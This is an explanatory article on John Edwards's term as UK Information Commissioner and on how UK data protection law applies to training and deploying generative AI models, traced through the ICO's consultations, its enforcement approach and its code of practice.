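# John Edwards, UK Information Commissioner from 2022 to 2026, on generative AI and data protection

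## Who was John Edwards, and why did a data protection regulator have a say over generative AI?

John Edwards, a New Zealand lawyer, was the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner from 3 January 2022 to 19 June 2026. He ran the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, which supervises how companies and public bodies use information about people. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than eleven months into his term. Much of the rest of his term coincided with a dispute about generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, and about whether developers may build it from material that people had put online for other reasons.

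Edwards practised law in Wellington for more than 20 years, specialising in information law, before serving as New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner from February 2014 to December 2021. According to *Government announces preferred candidate for Information Commissioner* (2021), from the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), he was then in his second five-year term and responsible for putting New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 into practice. From 2014 to 2017 he had also chaired the international body of privacy regulators now known as the Global Privacy Assembly. A committee of MPs questioned him in September 2021 and approved the choice, and the Queen appointed him for five years, according to *John Edwards is confirmed as the new Information Commissioner* (2021). "Privacy is a right not a privilege," he said on taking office, in the ICO's *New UK Information Commissioner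 begins term* (2022), adding that he wanted organisations to be able to respect people's privacy easily and still benefit from innovation with data.

Edwards resigned on 19 June 2026 after an independent workplace investigation. According to the ICO (2026), the investigation found a case to answer and behaviour below the standard expected of a public official. In a response quoted in *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (Markson, 2026), he disagreed with how the investigators had gone about their work, but accepted that he had at times shown poor judgement and made inappropriate attempts at humour that caused offence, and that his position had become untenable.

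### The ICO's powers over companies

The ICO is independent of ministers, although a government department sponsors it. It enforces the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018, which govern the use of personal data, and also handles freedom of information. The UK GDPR applies to some companies with no office in Britain, such as those that offer services to people there. This matters because most of the large AI developers are American.

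The ICO's formal powers take the form of notices:

- An information notice orders an organisation to hand over information.
- An assessment notice orders it to let ICO staff inspect its systems, documents or premises.
- An enforcement notice orders it to do something or to stop doing something, such as using a particular set of data.
- A penalty notice imposes a fine.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added to these powers. In a call for views on its enforcement guidance, the ICO (2025) described new powers to make people answer questions and organisations provide reports. The ICO can also issue warnings and reprimands, which carry no fine.

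Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as Parliament has since amended it, the maximum fine for a business is £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds £437.5 million, so it sets the limit for large technology companies. This maximum applies to breaches of the basic principles and of people's rights. A lower maximum, of £8.7 million or 2%, applies to breaches of duties such as keeping data secure. A company that ignores an information notice or an enforcement notice also faces the higher maximum, so it has little to gain by refusing to answer questions.

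The ICO must give notice that it intends to fine an organisation before doing so, and it must weigh factors such as how serious the failure was, whether it was deliberate and what the organisation gained. An enforcement notice might well hurt an AI developer more than a fine, because an order to stop using some data could mean withdrawing a model or retraining it.

A company can appeal against any of the four notices, and section 162 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* also lets it challenge the size of a fine without challenging the fine itself. The appeal goes to a tribunal in the General Regulatory Chamber, which the government's guide *Information rights* describes as independent of the government. The ICO's interpretation of the law therefore influences companies, but judges make the final decision on what the law means.

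### From one commissioner to a board

Throughout Edwards's term, the law gave all of the ICO's powers to the Commissioner personally, an arrangement known as a corporation sole. Every ICO decision between January 2022 and June 2026 therefore rested formally on his authority. But deputies took many decisions under a scheme of delegation, so an ICO paper from those years is not good evidence of Edwards's own view on a point unless he put his name to it.

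Edwards stepped back from his duties on 26 February 2026, and the ICO's executives and non-executive directors kept the office running. The ICO has explained that he remained Commissioner until he resigned. On 10 June Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive and a deputy commissioner, took on the responsibilities that the law reserves for the Commissioner.

The 2025 Act replaces the single office-holder with a board, the Information Commission, whose members answer collectively for decisions. The change took effect on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator's role and powers are unchanged, and references to the Information Commissioner in older laws now mean the Commission, as the ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025) explains. Arnold leads it as interim chief executive alongside seven non-executive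 members. The government was still recruiting a chair at the end of September, and DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026), dated 26 November, doesn't mention one in its description of the board.

### How one forum post comes under the law

The ICO has a say over generative AI because developers train their models on vast amounts of text and images, and a good deal of that is about people. No statute puts it in charge of AI as such. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), published while Edwards led the regulator, states that there is no "AI exemption" and that the law applies if an organisation processes personal data. This was a reply to some respondents to its 2024 consultation, who had argued that data protection law should not complicate the development of generative AI. "Processing" covers almost anything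 an organisation can do with data, from copying it to deleting it.

Suppose, for example, that in 2016 a teacher in Leeds wrote on a public forum for people with epilepsy that her seizures had come back and that she had given up driving. She used a nickname but mentioned her school and the subject she taught.

Her post is personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not it is public. The nickname makes no difference if a colleague could work out who she is from the rest of the post. Many developers base their compliance work on "personally identifiable information", which usually suggests names, phone numbers and the like, but the ICO warned them that the UK's legal definition of personal data is broader. A filter that removed names and phone numbers from the forum would leave her post unchanged.

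The post is also special category data, which is personal data on matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation. An organisation that wants to use such data must meet an extra legal condition under article 9 of the UK GDPR. One of these conditions covers information that people have manifestly made public about themselves. A developer might try to rely on it for the teacher's own post, but it would not cover a post in which her sister described the same illness.

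**Scraping.** Some years later, an AI developer's software copies the whole forum, along with millions of other web pages, to collect training data. This automated bulk copying is called web scraping. The forum's owner was already a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for that use. The developer also becomes a controller when it decides to copy the post for training. If it downloads a ready-made collection instead, whoever compiled the collection is likely to be a controller for that earlier copying.

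The developer first needs a lawful basis, because every use of personal data must meet at least one of the grounds in article 6 of the UK GDPR. In December 2024 there were six, and the ICO thought that five of them, including consent and contract, were unlikely to fit this kind of scraping. That left legitimate interests, which depends on a three-part test of purpose, necessity and balance against people's rights. Many developers told the ICO that they did not intend to process personal data and picked it up only incidentally. The ICO replied that the law applies regardless of intention.

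The developer must also tell people what it is doing with their data. If contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort, it can make the information public instead. The teacher knows nothing about any of this. The ICO calls such use invisible processing, and it objected to the argument that people should expect scraping because it is now common practice. Someone who wrote to fellow patients in 2016 would hardly have expected her words to train a chatbot. The scraping meets two of the criteria on the ICO's list of high-risk activities, because it is invisible and uses new technology, so the developer must assess the risks in writing before it starts.

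In pre-training, the developer then runs the text through the model and adjusts billions of numerical settings so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer decides on this too, so it is still the controller, and its lawful basis has to cover the training as well as the copying. It must also build safeguards into the system from the start, in a way that lets people use their information rights, which are the rights to be told how their data is used, to see, correct or erase it, and to object to its use.

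The teacher would find these rights hard to use. If she asked for a copy of whatever the developer held on her, it might reply that it could not find her among billions of documents. Article 11 of the UK GDPR gives some protection to organisations that cannot identify the person asking. The ICO accepted that the article might be relevant to generative AI, but said that developers must demonstrate that they cannot identify people and must give them the chance to supply more information. The teacher could send her nickname and the address of the forum page, which would probably allow the developer to find the post in its training data. Removing the post's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the page from a dataset.

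Any one page usually has only a small, diffuse effect on a model during training, but models memorise some passages, especially those that appear many times in the training data. If other sites had copied the teacher's post, the model might be able to reproduce it nearly word for word.

Whether a trained model contains personal data is disputed. Some developers told the ICO that their models do not "store" any, but the ICO pointed to its 2020 guidance, which said that AI models can contain personal data. It based that view on model inversion attacks, which reconstruct training data from the model's behaviour, and membership inference attacks, which reveal whether a particular person's data was in the training set. In 2024 the ICO took a fairly cautious position, saying that models "may embed" training data in a form that allows someone to retrieve it, and that more research is needed on when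 this happens.

If the model contains the teacher's post, the developer's duties to keep data secure and to respect her rights apply to the model itself, and releasing the model for anyone to download also releases her medical history. Someone who downloads and runs a copy may then become a controller as well.

**The chatbot's answer.** Finally, suppose a recruitment agency builds a chatbot on the model. An employee asks it about teachers at the school in Leeds, and it replies that one of them has epilepsy and cannot drive. The agency is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in a product or service. It chose to use the chatbot for recruitment, so it is a controller for that use. The developer may also be a controller.

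The ICO thought that developers and deployers would often be joint controllers. *ICO gen AI consultation response*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that when a developer keeps a model closed and customers can only use it from outside, the developer makes the decisions that shape its answers, and the deployer may have no meaningful control over them. Joint controllership addresses this by making both responsible. According to the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, one technology company argued that joint controllership creates confusion and that clear contracts would work better. Others feared that it would slow down replies to people who ask for their data. The ICO kept its position, and said that developers who rely on licence terms to control what deployers do must show that the terms contain effective data protection requirements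 and that deployers meet them.

Accuracy matters most at this stage. The chatbot may report seizures that the teacher stopped having years ago, or attribute her illness to a colleague. A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data, and the person can ask for a correction. Some respondents to the consultation argued that court rulings on search engines should settle such questions, since search engines crawl the same pages. The ICO doubted this because a search engine links to an existing page and people can ask it to remove the link, whereas a generative model produces something new and its developer's current practices make erasure difficult.

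The teacher can complain to the agency or the developer. Since 19 June 2026, controllers have had to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay, as the law firm CMS notes in *United Kingdom*, its overview of enforcement. If that doesn't resolve her complaint, she can go to the regulator.

### What data protection law does not reach

The teacher may also own the copyright in her post, but the ICO has no power to decide whether a developer infringed it. Of the 77 organisations that answered the ICO's consultation questions about web scraping, 18 came from the creative industries, more than from any other sector. Many of these argued that scraping breaks copyright law and so cannot have a lawful basis under data protection law either. The ICO agreed that processing that is unlawful under copyright law is also unlawful under data protection law. But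 it refused to decide whether scraping infringes copyright, which leaves writers and artists to seek an answer from the courts or Parliament.

The other main limit is the definition of personal data, which covers only living people. The teacher's account of her late grandfather's illness would fall outside it, unless it also revealed something about her own health. So would recipes, weather records and most computer code, however much of them a developer copies. Many of the harms that people fear from AI don't involve personal data either. A chatbot may explain how to make a poison, or image generators may take away an illustrator's income. Even if the damage is serious, the ICO has no data protection case to bring if no one's personal data played a part in it.

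## How did Edwards think AI should be regulated?

Edwards did not think these limits justified a separate AI law. For most of his term, he argued that data protection law already applied to AI whenever it used personal data, and that the ICO's job was to explain that law early and choose carefully where to enforce it. But his view of how much help businesses needed changed. By January 2025, he was promising ministers a single set of rules on AI and supporting temporary exemptions from some existing rules.

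### A law that already applied

On 6 December 2023 Edwards (2023) told a summit held by techUK, the technology industry's trade association, that there was "no regulatory lacuna" and that the same rules applied to AI as always. He explained his reasoning more fully in a speech at a New Scientist conference in May 2024, which the ICO published as *No regulatory wild west* (2024). He said people often complained that companies could release digital products without the checks that apply to medicines or aircraft. He replied that data protection law is technology-neutral, so its general duties, such as openness and accuracy, apply to the data whatever technology is used. He said this law had been the main form of regulation for new technologies since 1984, when the ICO began.

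The comparison with aircraft is weak because a regulator certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas an AI developer assesses the data protection risks of its own model and can usually release it without asking the ICO.

At techUK he also relied on a point his colleague Stephen Almond had made to a House of Lords committee. Developers and deployers both handle personal data, so the ICO can step in anywhere between the training of a model and its use in a product. If the ICO deals with bias in the model itself, the bias doesn't spread to what other companies build on it.

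He sounded less certain in February 2024, when he spoke to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Edwards (2024), in *John Edwards speaks at IAPP's Data Protection Intensive UK*, asked how far the current law applied to AI and where the gaps might be. The questions may have been rhetorical, since according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Vows to Safeguard Privacy in AI Era*, he insisted at the same event that AI needed no bespoke regulation at this stage. He expected people to stop talking about "AI regulation" within a few years, because AI would be part of every regulator's work. By May he was again saying there was no gap.

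### The lesson of social media

Edwards thought that regulators had reacted too slowly to social media. He called for a more assertive response to generative AI in an interview with the news service MLex, published in November 2023 (Swift, 2023, *Edwards seeks 'agile enforcement' for final three years as ICO chief*). He promised the IAPP in February 2024 that the ICO would not "miss the boat" this time, and repeated the promise in May.

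His main remedy was to publish the ICO's thinking before it was final, through the 2024 consultation on generative AI, so that developers could respond while they were still making decisions. The ICO also published forecasts of technologies likely to arrive within two to seven years. This was quicker than the response to social media, but the second part of the consultation came out fifteen months after ChatGPT, when developers had already copied much of the web.

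### Privacy from the start, and the case for trust

Edwards said in May 2024 that protection for personal data had to be "baked in from the very start" of development. He had told the techUK audience to ask prospective users what worried them and to include the answers in the written risk assessment. The ICO would help through its "sandbox", in which companies test a product with ICO staff before launch, and through an advice service that aimed to answer questions within 10 to 15 working days. One law firm had asked the service how to use generative AI to draft replies to clients.

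The argument for early protection is stronger for generative AI than for most products, because it is so hard to remove someone's data from a trained model. In March 2025, in *John Edwards speaks at IAPP's Data Protection Intensive UK 2025*, Edwards also told privacy professionals not to push responsibility for their own compliance onto the people whose data they held.

The reason he gave most often was trust. At techUK he cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38% a year earlier. People who don't trust AI will use it less, he argued, so society will get less benefit and growth from it. In June 2025 he told an event with the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, that reckless uses of technology, rather than the technology itself, threatened trust (Edwards, 2025, *John Edwards speaks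 at ICO's event with the AI APPG in Parliament*).

His own figures don't fit this claim very well. He noted in 2024 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in about two months, and in February 2026 he put its users at about a tenth of the world's population. Many people evidently use AI while worrying about it. Trust may matter more where someone else chooses the system, as with welfare decisions or recruitment, because councils and employers have reputations to protect, but Edwards usually made a broader claim than that.

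### "Non-compliance with data protection will not be profitable"

At techUK in December 2023, Edwards warned companies against misusing data to get ahead of competitors who obey the law. He said the ICO would seek fines in proportion to what they had gained. It could also order a company to stop using data and delete it.

Fines may be a weak deterrent because the law caps them, and a model built on unlawfully collected data might be worth far more than the maximum. Deletion orders have no such cap, but Edwards chose an awkward example. In 2022 the ICO had fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million for scraping billions of photographs and ordered it to delete those of UK residents. By the time of the speech, a tribunal had ruled that Clearview was outside the reach of UK data protection law, and Edwards was seeking permission to appeal.

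### "Agile" enforcement with limited resources

Under the "agile" enforcement that Edwards described to MLex, the ICO would give guidance and advice to companies that wanted to comply, and keep warnings, fines and court action for cases that needed them. He told the IAPP in March 2025 that he wanted to regulate for "outcomes, not outputs", so he would rather count changes in what companies did than the documents or fines his office produced.

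Edwards's best example of an effective threat involved cookie banners rather than AI. The ICO checked the UK's 100 most popular websites, found 53 whose cookie banners might break the law, and gave them 30 days to change. By February 2024, 38 had complied and four more had promised to, and a year later he was planning to cover the top 1,000. Compliance is harder to check with AI developers, because the ICO can't inspect their training data from outside as it can a cookie banner.

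He also used individual cases to influence other companies. In 2023 he said the ICO's provisional notice against Snap over its chatbot was a signal to the rest of the industry. In 2025 he called the ICO's investigations of TikTok, Reddit and Imgur a "warning shot" to smaller firms.

He defended these choices at length in February 2026, in *John Edwards speaks at IAPP UK Intensive 2026*, the day before he stepped back from his duties. Complaints from the public had risen from just over 40,000 in 2024/25 to 66,000 the next year, with more than a month left. Different people wanted him to put more staff on complaints, investigate every data breach, produce more guidance for business, or audit every government cloud contract. He called these valid arguments but said the ICO could not do everything at once. He would put resources where the potential for harm was greatest and where the public stood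 to benefit, which he took to be AI and biometrics, children's privacy and online tracking.

By then, Edwards was using the Clearview case as his example of the drawbacks of litigation. Four years into his term, it was still waiting for a hearing in the Court of Appeal. He thought it was right to bring the case, but said that such cases often fail to give the public or industry answers when they need them. In a talk to a New Zealand audience the year before, reported in Biometric Update's *Biometrics, age-appropriate design on the mind of UK Information Commissioner*, he complained that the tribunal had taken a year just to respond to the ICO's request for an appeal.

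People who complain bear much of the burden of this approach. *The ICO at a turning point*, by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, reports that the ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26 and responded to 69.5% of them within six months, down from 98.4% the year before. If the teacher in Leeds complained about the chatbot, she might wait more than six months for an answer.

### Is the existing law enough?

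Businesses object that general principles are too vague to follow when building a product. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a lawyer who found the existing guidance hard to apply, particularly where a developer has to limit the data it collects and also avoid bias. For example, a company checking whether its recruitment tool treats disabled applicants unfairly may need to know which applicants are disabled, but the law also requires it to collect no more data than it needs.

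Edwards accepted some of this. In February 2024 he said that businesses could find it difficult to tell what was lawful, and he presented the meaning of "accuracy" in generative AI as an open question. At first he offered consultation and advice. On 16 January 2025 he went further in a letter to the Prime Minister and two other ministers, which the ICO (2025) published. He wrote that regulatory uncertainty could be a barrier to investment in AI, promised a single set of rules for developers and users of AI, and said he would support legislation to make them a statutory code. He also proposed "time-limited derogation from specific regulatory requirements", so that businesses could test ideas under ICO supervision, as they can in Japan and South Korea.

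This was his clearest shift. The code is compatible with his earlier statements, because a law can cover every use of personal data and still need explaining. The exemptions are harder to reconcile with them, because they imply that the law is too strict in places and prevents some experiments worth running.

Other critics worry about harms that don't involve personal data, and Edwards had described some himself. At techUK he mentioned fears that an AI system might learn to start its own biological laboratory. The ICO could do little about such harms. His answer in May 2024 was for regulators to cooperate. The ICO works with Ofcom, the communications regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, and the Competition and Markets Authority in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but none of the four is responsible for biological safety. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned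 the ICO, Ofcom and the equality regulator, it began by observing that all three had remits that included AI but none focused exclusively on it.

In the same speech Edwards said that each of the government's five principles for AI corresponds to a principle of data protection. The match is poor for the first, which covers safety, security and robustness. Data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data secure, but a model can be secure in that sense and still give someone dangerous instructions.

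These gaps are the main argument for a dedicated AI law. The European Union passed one in 2024, and many of its duties apply whether or not a system uses personal data. The UK has no equivalent, and Privacy Laws & Business's *UK Report November 2026* (2026) notes that the government's long-promised AI bill has not appeared. *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* (Figueiredo, 2026), published in August, said this left a sizeable gap in AI governance, which the ICO's plans could help to fill. Edwards was right that AI was not unregulated, and data protection law does cover the scraping and training that this dispute is mostly about. But Britain may still need more AI regulation, and other regulators can handle the rest, as he said they would, only if they have the powers to do so.

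### Protection and growth

Edwards maintained that protecting people and promoting growth went together. The AI and biometrics strategy that he launched in June 2025, the ICO's *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, follows from that view. In it the ICO argued that both public distrust and uncertainty about the law were holding back the use of AI. It cited surveys in which concern about AI in welfare decisions had risen from 44% to 59% in two years, while just 8% of UK organisations reported using AI decision-making tools on personal data in 2024. It had no evidence that the distrust caused the low use. The ICO made four commitments:

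- to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions;
- to work with the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, so that they train them lawfully;
- to make automated decisions fairer, starting with recruitment and public services;
- to ensure that police use facial recognition fairly and proportionately.

The ICO said it would not hesitate to use its formal powers against organisations that used personal data "recklessly" or tried to avoid their responsibilities. A developer that broke data protection law without being reckless, and cooperated with the ICO, probably had less reason to expect a fine.

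Meta is an example of how the two aims could conflict. In his January 2025 letter, Edwards named it among the companies releasing products in the UK before the EU, and credited this to Britain's "more predictable and pragmatic" regulation. Five months later, he told the parliamentary event that the ICO had recently asked Meta to review its plans to train generative AI on Facebook and Instagram users' data.

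Ministers pressed harder for growth in 2026. On 28 January, the technology and business secretaries asked regulators to publish plans by May (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). They wanted guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, sandboxes where useful, and annual reports on the growth and innovation that regulators had enabled, but they also said that adoption relied on public confidence in AI's safety. The request went to 19 regulators, according to Wiggin's *ICO outlines its role in enabling AI-powered innovation*.

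Two days later Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, sent ministers an update on the previous year's promises (ICO, 2026). He wrote that the code would make the UK "the destination of choice" for AI developers wanting to test ideas before entering the European market.

Arnold also signed the ICO's full answer, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*. The ICO (2026) announced it on 29 May, while Edwards was away from his duties. Protection was more prominent in this letter. Linkomies's *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* reports that the ICO promised the public a guide to how online AI tools use their data, and small firms and public bodies help with checking AI products before buying them. It would also publish guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

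### The code of practice

The code that Edwards had promised in January 2025 became a legal requirement on 12 May 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), regulations in force from that day require the Commissioner to prepare a code on using personal data to develop and use AI and to make automated decisions. The code must cover children's data, and an independent panel will examine it before it goes to Parliament.

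The regulations place no new duties on businesses. But once the code is final, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when it decides whether to enforce the law. Ordinary guidance doesn't carry that weight. A developer that ignored the code would therefore find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

The ICO was still gathering evidence for the code in late 2026, after Edwards had left. On 8 October it opened a call for evidence on AI agents, a 37-page document covering questions such as who counts as the controller when an agent acts for someone. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the answers will inform the code. Arnold & Porter expect the code to take effect in 2027 at the earliest, at least about two years after Edwards told ministers that uncertainty was putting investment at risk.

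## When did the ICO say a developer may train a model on personal data?

Until the code takes effect, the ICO's fullest account of how the law applies to training is the one it published on 12 December 2024, after a year of consultation. The ICO said developers could train a model on scraped personal data if they passed the legitimate interests test, but warned that they might struggle to show that they did.

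The ICO consulted in five chapters, each setting out a provisional view and asking for evidence. The first opened on 15 January 2024, as Compliance Week reported, and the last in August. In all, 192 organisations and 22 members of the public responded. The ICO also met technology firms, the creative industries and civil society groups, and exchanged views with the French regulator. The ICO's positions were presented by Stephen Almond, its executive director for regulatory risk, rather than by Edwards. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024) complained of a "serious lack of transparency" about training data.

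The ICO (2024) gave these figures for each chapter:

| Chapter | Opened (2024) | Organisations responding | Survey respondents who agreed | ICO's view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for web scraping | January | 77 | 19 of 31 (61%) | Updated |
| Purpose limitation | February | 46 | 12 of 16 (75%) | Kept |
| Accuracy | April | 25 | 4 of 9 (44%) | Kept |
| Information rights | May | 28 | 3 of 6 (50%) | Updated |
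| Controllership | August | 16 | 5 of 7 (71%) | Kept |

The percentages are weak evidence of agreement because the ICO included only survey responses in them, and most people replied by email. The 61% figure on lawful basis leaves out 47 emailed responses.

### Why only legitimate interests was left

The ICO gave a reason for ruling out each of the other five lawful bases:

- **Consent:** the developer has no relationship with the people whose pages it copies, and they could not have foreseen this use when they posted. They would also find it hard to withdraw consent later, because removing their data might mean retraining the model at great expense.
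- **Contract:** people whose data a developer scrapes have no contract with it.
- **Legal obligation:** no law requires developers to scrape the web.
- **Vital interests:** this basis is for protecting someone's life, which training a model does not do.
- **Public task:** the activity must be set out in law or form part of an official role. Commercial developers can't meet that condition, and the ICO thought public bodies were very unlikely to.

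Respondents from the creative industries often suggested that developers rely on consent. The ICO replied that consent in data protection law differs from permission under copyright law, and that a creator dealing with a more powerful company may not be free to refuse.

These reasons apply to scraping. A company that wants to train a model on what its own customers type into a chatbot has a relationship with them and can ask their permission.

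### The three-part test

Suppose a company copies several hundred million web pages to train a chatbot, including the forum post in which the teacher in Leeds wrote about her epilepsy. To rely on legitimate interests, the company must identify a legitimate purpose, show that scraping is necessary for it, and show that people's rights and interests don't outweigh the company's.

Many technology firms argued that generative AI is valuable to society, and several respondents said that all of it is innovative and all innovation is beneficial. Civil society groups and the creative industries pointed to harms, such as people being unable to find out how companies use their data. The ICO told developers to produce evidence of benefits rather than assume them. A generic or trivial interest can pass this part of the test, but it will carry less weight when the developer balances it against people's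 rights. So rather than say that it is advancing AI, the company would do better to say that it is building an assistant to draft letters and summarise documents, and to publish trials in which the assistant saved people time.

Developers and law firms objected that a developer can't be so specific, because customers will find unplanned uses for a general-purpose model. They are right about the unplanned uses, but unless the company names a definite purpose, nobody can judge how much data it needs, and any amount of scraping will look necessary.

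The ICO changed its position on necessity. In January 2024 it thought most training probably required data on the scale that scraping provides. Developers agreed, and said varied data makes models perform better and helps them avoid bias. The creative industries replied that developers could license data from publishers. The ICO then received evidence that some publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. By December it regarded the question as unsettled, and expected any developer that scraped the web to explain why it could not use another source.

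The publishers showed that licensed data exists, but not that there is enough of it to train a large model. Both sides also had money at stake, since publishers want to sell licences and developers would rather not buy them. Still, the change made the developer responsible for proving its case. The chatbot company would need to record which archives it had considered and what its model could not do without scraped pages. It might also have to explain why it hadn't used synthetic data, which an algorithm generates to resemble real data, although the ICO did not know how much real data this could replace. Licensing wouldn't remove every privacy problem either, because someone named in a licensed news article may know no more about the training than the teacher does.

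The balancing test is probably the hardest for the company to pass. Developers wanted the ICO to give weight to the benefits of AI. Many civil society groups and creative organisations argued that people's rights would usually prevail, because people lose control of their data when they don't know who has it. The ICO did not say that either side always wins, but it counted invisible processing, which people don't know is happening, heavily against developers. The ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* had explained that people need to know their data is being used before they can exercise any of their other rights, such as the right to object.

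Some developers thought a public notice only had to say that they used "publicly-accessible information", and trade bodies worried that more detail would reveal trade secrets. The ICO said many developers were failing even their basic duty to inform people. It wanted them to publish enough detail for people and publishers to understand what personal data they had collected. For the chatbot company, a searchable list of the sites it had scraped would come much closer to this than a sentence in its privacy policy.

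The ICO had also asked which technical safeguards might help a developer pass, but most of the suggestions were theoretical or only proofs of concept. It therefore couldn't say which measures would be enough. For developers, this was the main weakness of the ICO's position, because they could find out what counted against them but not what they had to do to pass.

Financial harm also counts in the balancing test. The ICO gave the example of a fashion model who loses income because a generative AI model used their personal data to create an avatar that replaces them in a show. The loss is relevant because it comes from the use of that person's own data.

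*Taking full advantage of generative AI benefits*, from the industry body techUK, warned more broadly that overly rigid interpretations of the law could stifle innovation. One respondent to the consultation said that making developers control what others did with their models would have a "chilling effect" on open-source AI in the UK. Other respondents thought it was too late to object to scraping, since the leading models already depended on it. The ICO's own analysis suggested that using less scraped data would probably cost developers more than they gained, though the ICO had too few responses to judge the effect on the whole market.

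None of this persuaded the ICO to allow an "AI exemption". It's hard to see how it could have accepted the argument that it was too late, because that would have rewarded the companies that scraped data before asking whether they could.

### Information rights in a trained model

Suppose the teacher does find out, and asks the company to erase her post. The company can delete the page from its training data. If the model has memorised the post, the company might add an output filter, which checks the chatbot's answers and blocks any that mention her. Technology firms favoured filters, and said retraining a model to remove someone's data was impractical or impossible. Civil society groups replied that users can easily get around filters with carefully worded prompts. The ICO said a filter may not be enough, because it doesn't remove the data from the model.

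Machine unlearning would address this by adjusting the model to remove the influence of particular data. But in 2024 the ICO said existing techniques could not handle models as large as those used in generative AI.

The ICO concluded that developers must be able to deal with requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model. The industry had given it no clear evidence of practical ways to do this. It warned that a developer's processing may be unlawful without effective tools for handling requests, depending on its lawful basis. Civil society groups wanted a firmer rule requiring developers that can't uphold people's rights to retrain their models on compliant data. The ICO did not adopt that rule, which would probably have put it in conflict with most of the large developers at once.

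Even if the tools were perfect, the teacher could not always insist on erasure. A developer that relies on legitimate interests can refuse if it has an overriding reason to keep using the data, although it must consider each request separately. It can't use that reason to refuse a correction if she has evidence that the data is wrong. She would therefore have a stronger case if the model's output stated that she still had seizures when they had stopped years ago.

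Technology trade bodies relied on article 11 to argue that data in a model isn't personal data if the developer cannot tell whom it relates to. The ICO rejected such a broad use of the article and told developers to assess each case separately.

### Purpose, accuracy and responsibility

Data protection law generally requires organisations to collect data for a specific purpose and not to reuse it for an incompatible one. The ICO treated training a model and building an application on that model as separate purposes. A social network that wanted to train a model on old posts would have to check that the training was compatible with its original reason for collecting them.

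The ICO said that how accurate a model must be depends on what people will use it for, so a tool for inventing stories is allowed more factual errors than one that answers medical questions. A large developer objected that it could not verify all the personal data in its training set. The ICO accepted that verification has limits, but expected developers to understand how accurate their training data was and to be open about it.

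The ICO also maintained that the facts determine who is a controller, regardless of the contract. It held that a developer that uses a customer's data to improve its own model becomes a controller, because it is using the data for its own purposes. Some respondents had argued that the developer would not become a controller, because the customer would benefit too.

### The law after the 2025 Act

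The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left most of this unchanged. Key provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters* (2026). The general ban on using personal data to make significant, fully automated decisions now applies only to decisions based at least partly on special category data. This change matters much more to an employer that lets AI reject job applicants than to a developer training a model.

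The Act also added a seventh lawful basis, for a short list of purposes such as national security, emergencies and preventing crime. Training a commercial chatbot would not normally qualify. In May 2026 the law firm EM Law (2026) reported that contract, legal obligation, vital interests and public task were still unlikely to work as bases for training on scraped data. The chatbot company would therefore still have to pass the three-part test.

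On 8 October 2026, nearly four months after Edwards resigned, the ICO published a further report on its legal positions, along with commitments from ten developers to improve their practices. Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, writes in the analysis *Mind the gap* that the report covered transparency, lawful basis, information rights, personal data in models and special category data.

The ICO now acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with the law. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* quotes it as saying that it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. In 2024 it had mostly looked to developers for solutions, so involving the government suggests that it no longer expected them to solve every problem alone.

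One of these problems is what to do about personal data inside a model, which the ICO had left open in 2024. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) notes that the ICO returned to the question in the October report. According to Heaton's *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026), the ICO still had no general solution for someone who wanted their details removed from a trained model.

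The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, had said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. This test gave developers something to measure, which the ICO's 2024 position did not.

Training on special category data is even harder to justify. Jameson points out that no condition in article 9 fits model training neatly, yet a developer that scrapes widely is likely to collect some of this data. In 2024 the ICO made only one exception to its view that a developer's intentions are irrelevant. Article 9 would not apply if someone could infer a sensitive fact from the data but the developer did not intend to infer it.

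The EDPB has proposed a way through in its draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. Drawing on an EU court ruling about search engines, it suggests that incidental collection of special category data may fall outside the article 9 ban in some cases, if it meets four conditions:

- the processing resembles what a search engine does;
- the developer did not intend to collect the data;
- it was genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether scraping would capture such data;
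- the developer takes measures to prevent the data from spreading.

The chatbot company would probably fail the third condition for the teacher's post, because anyone can predict that an epilepsy forum will contain health data. It would have a better case if she had mentioned her seizures in passing on a gardening website.

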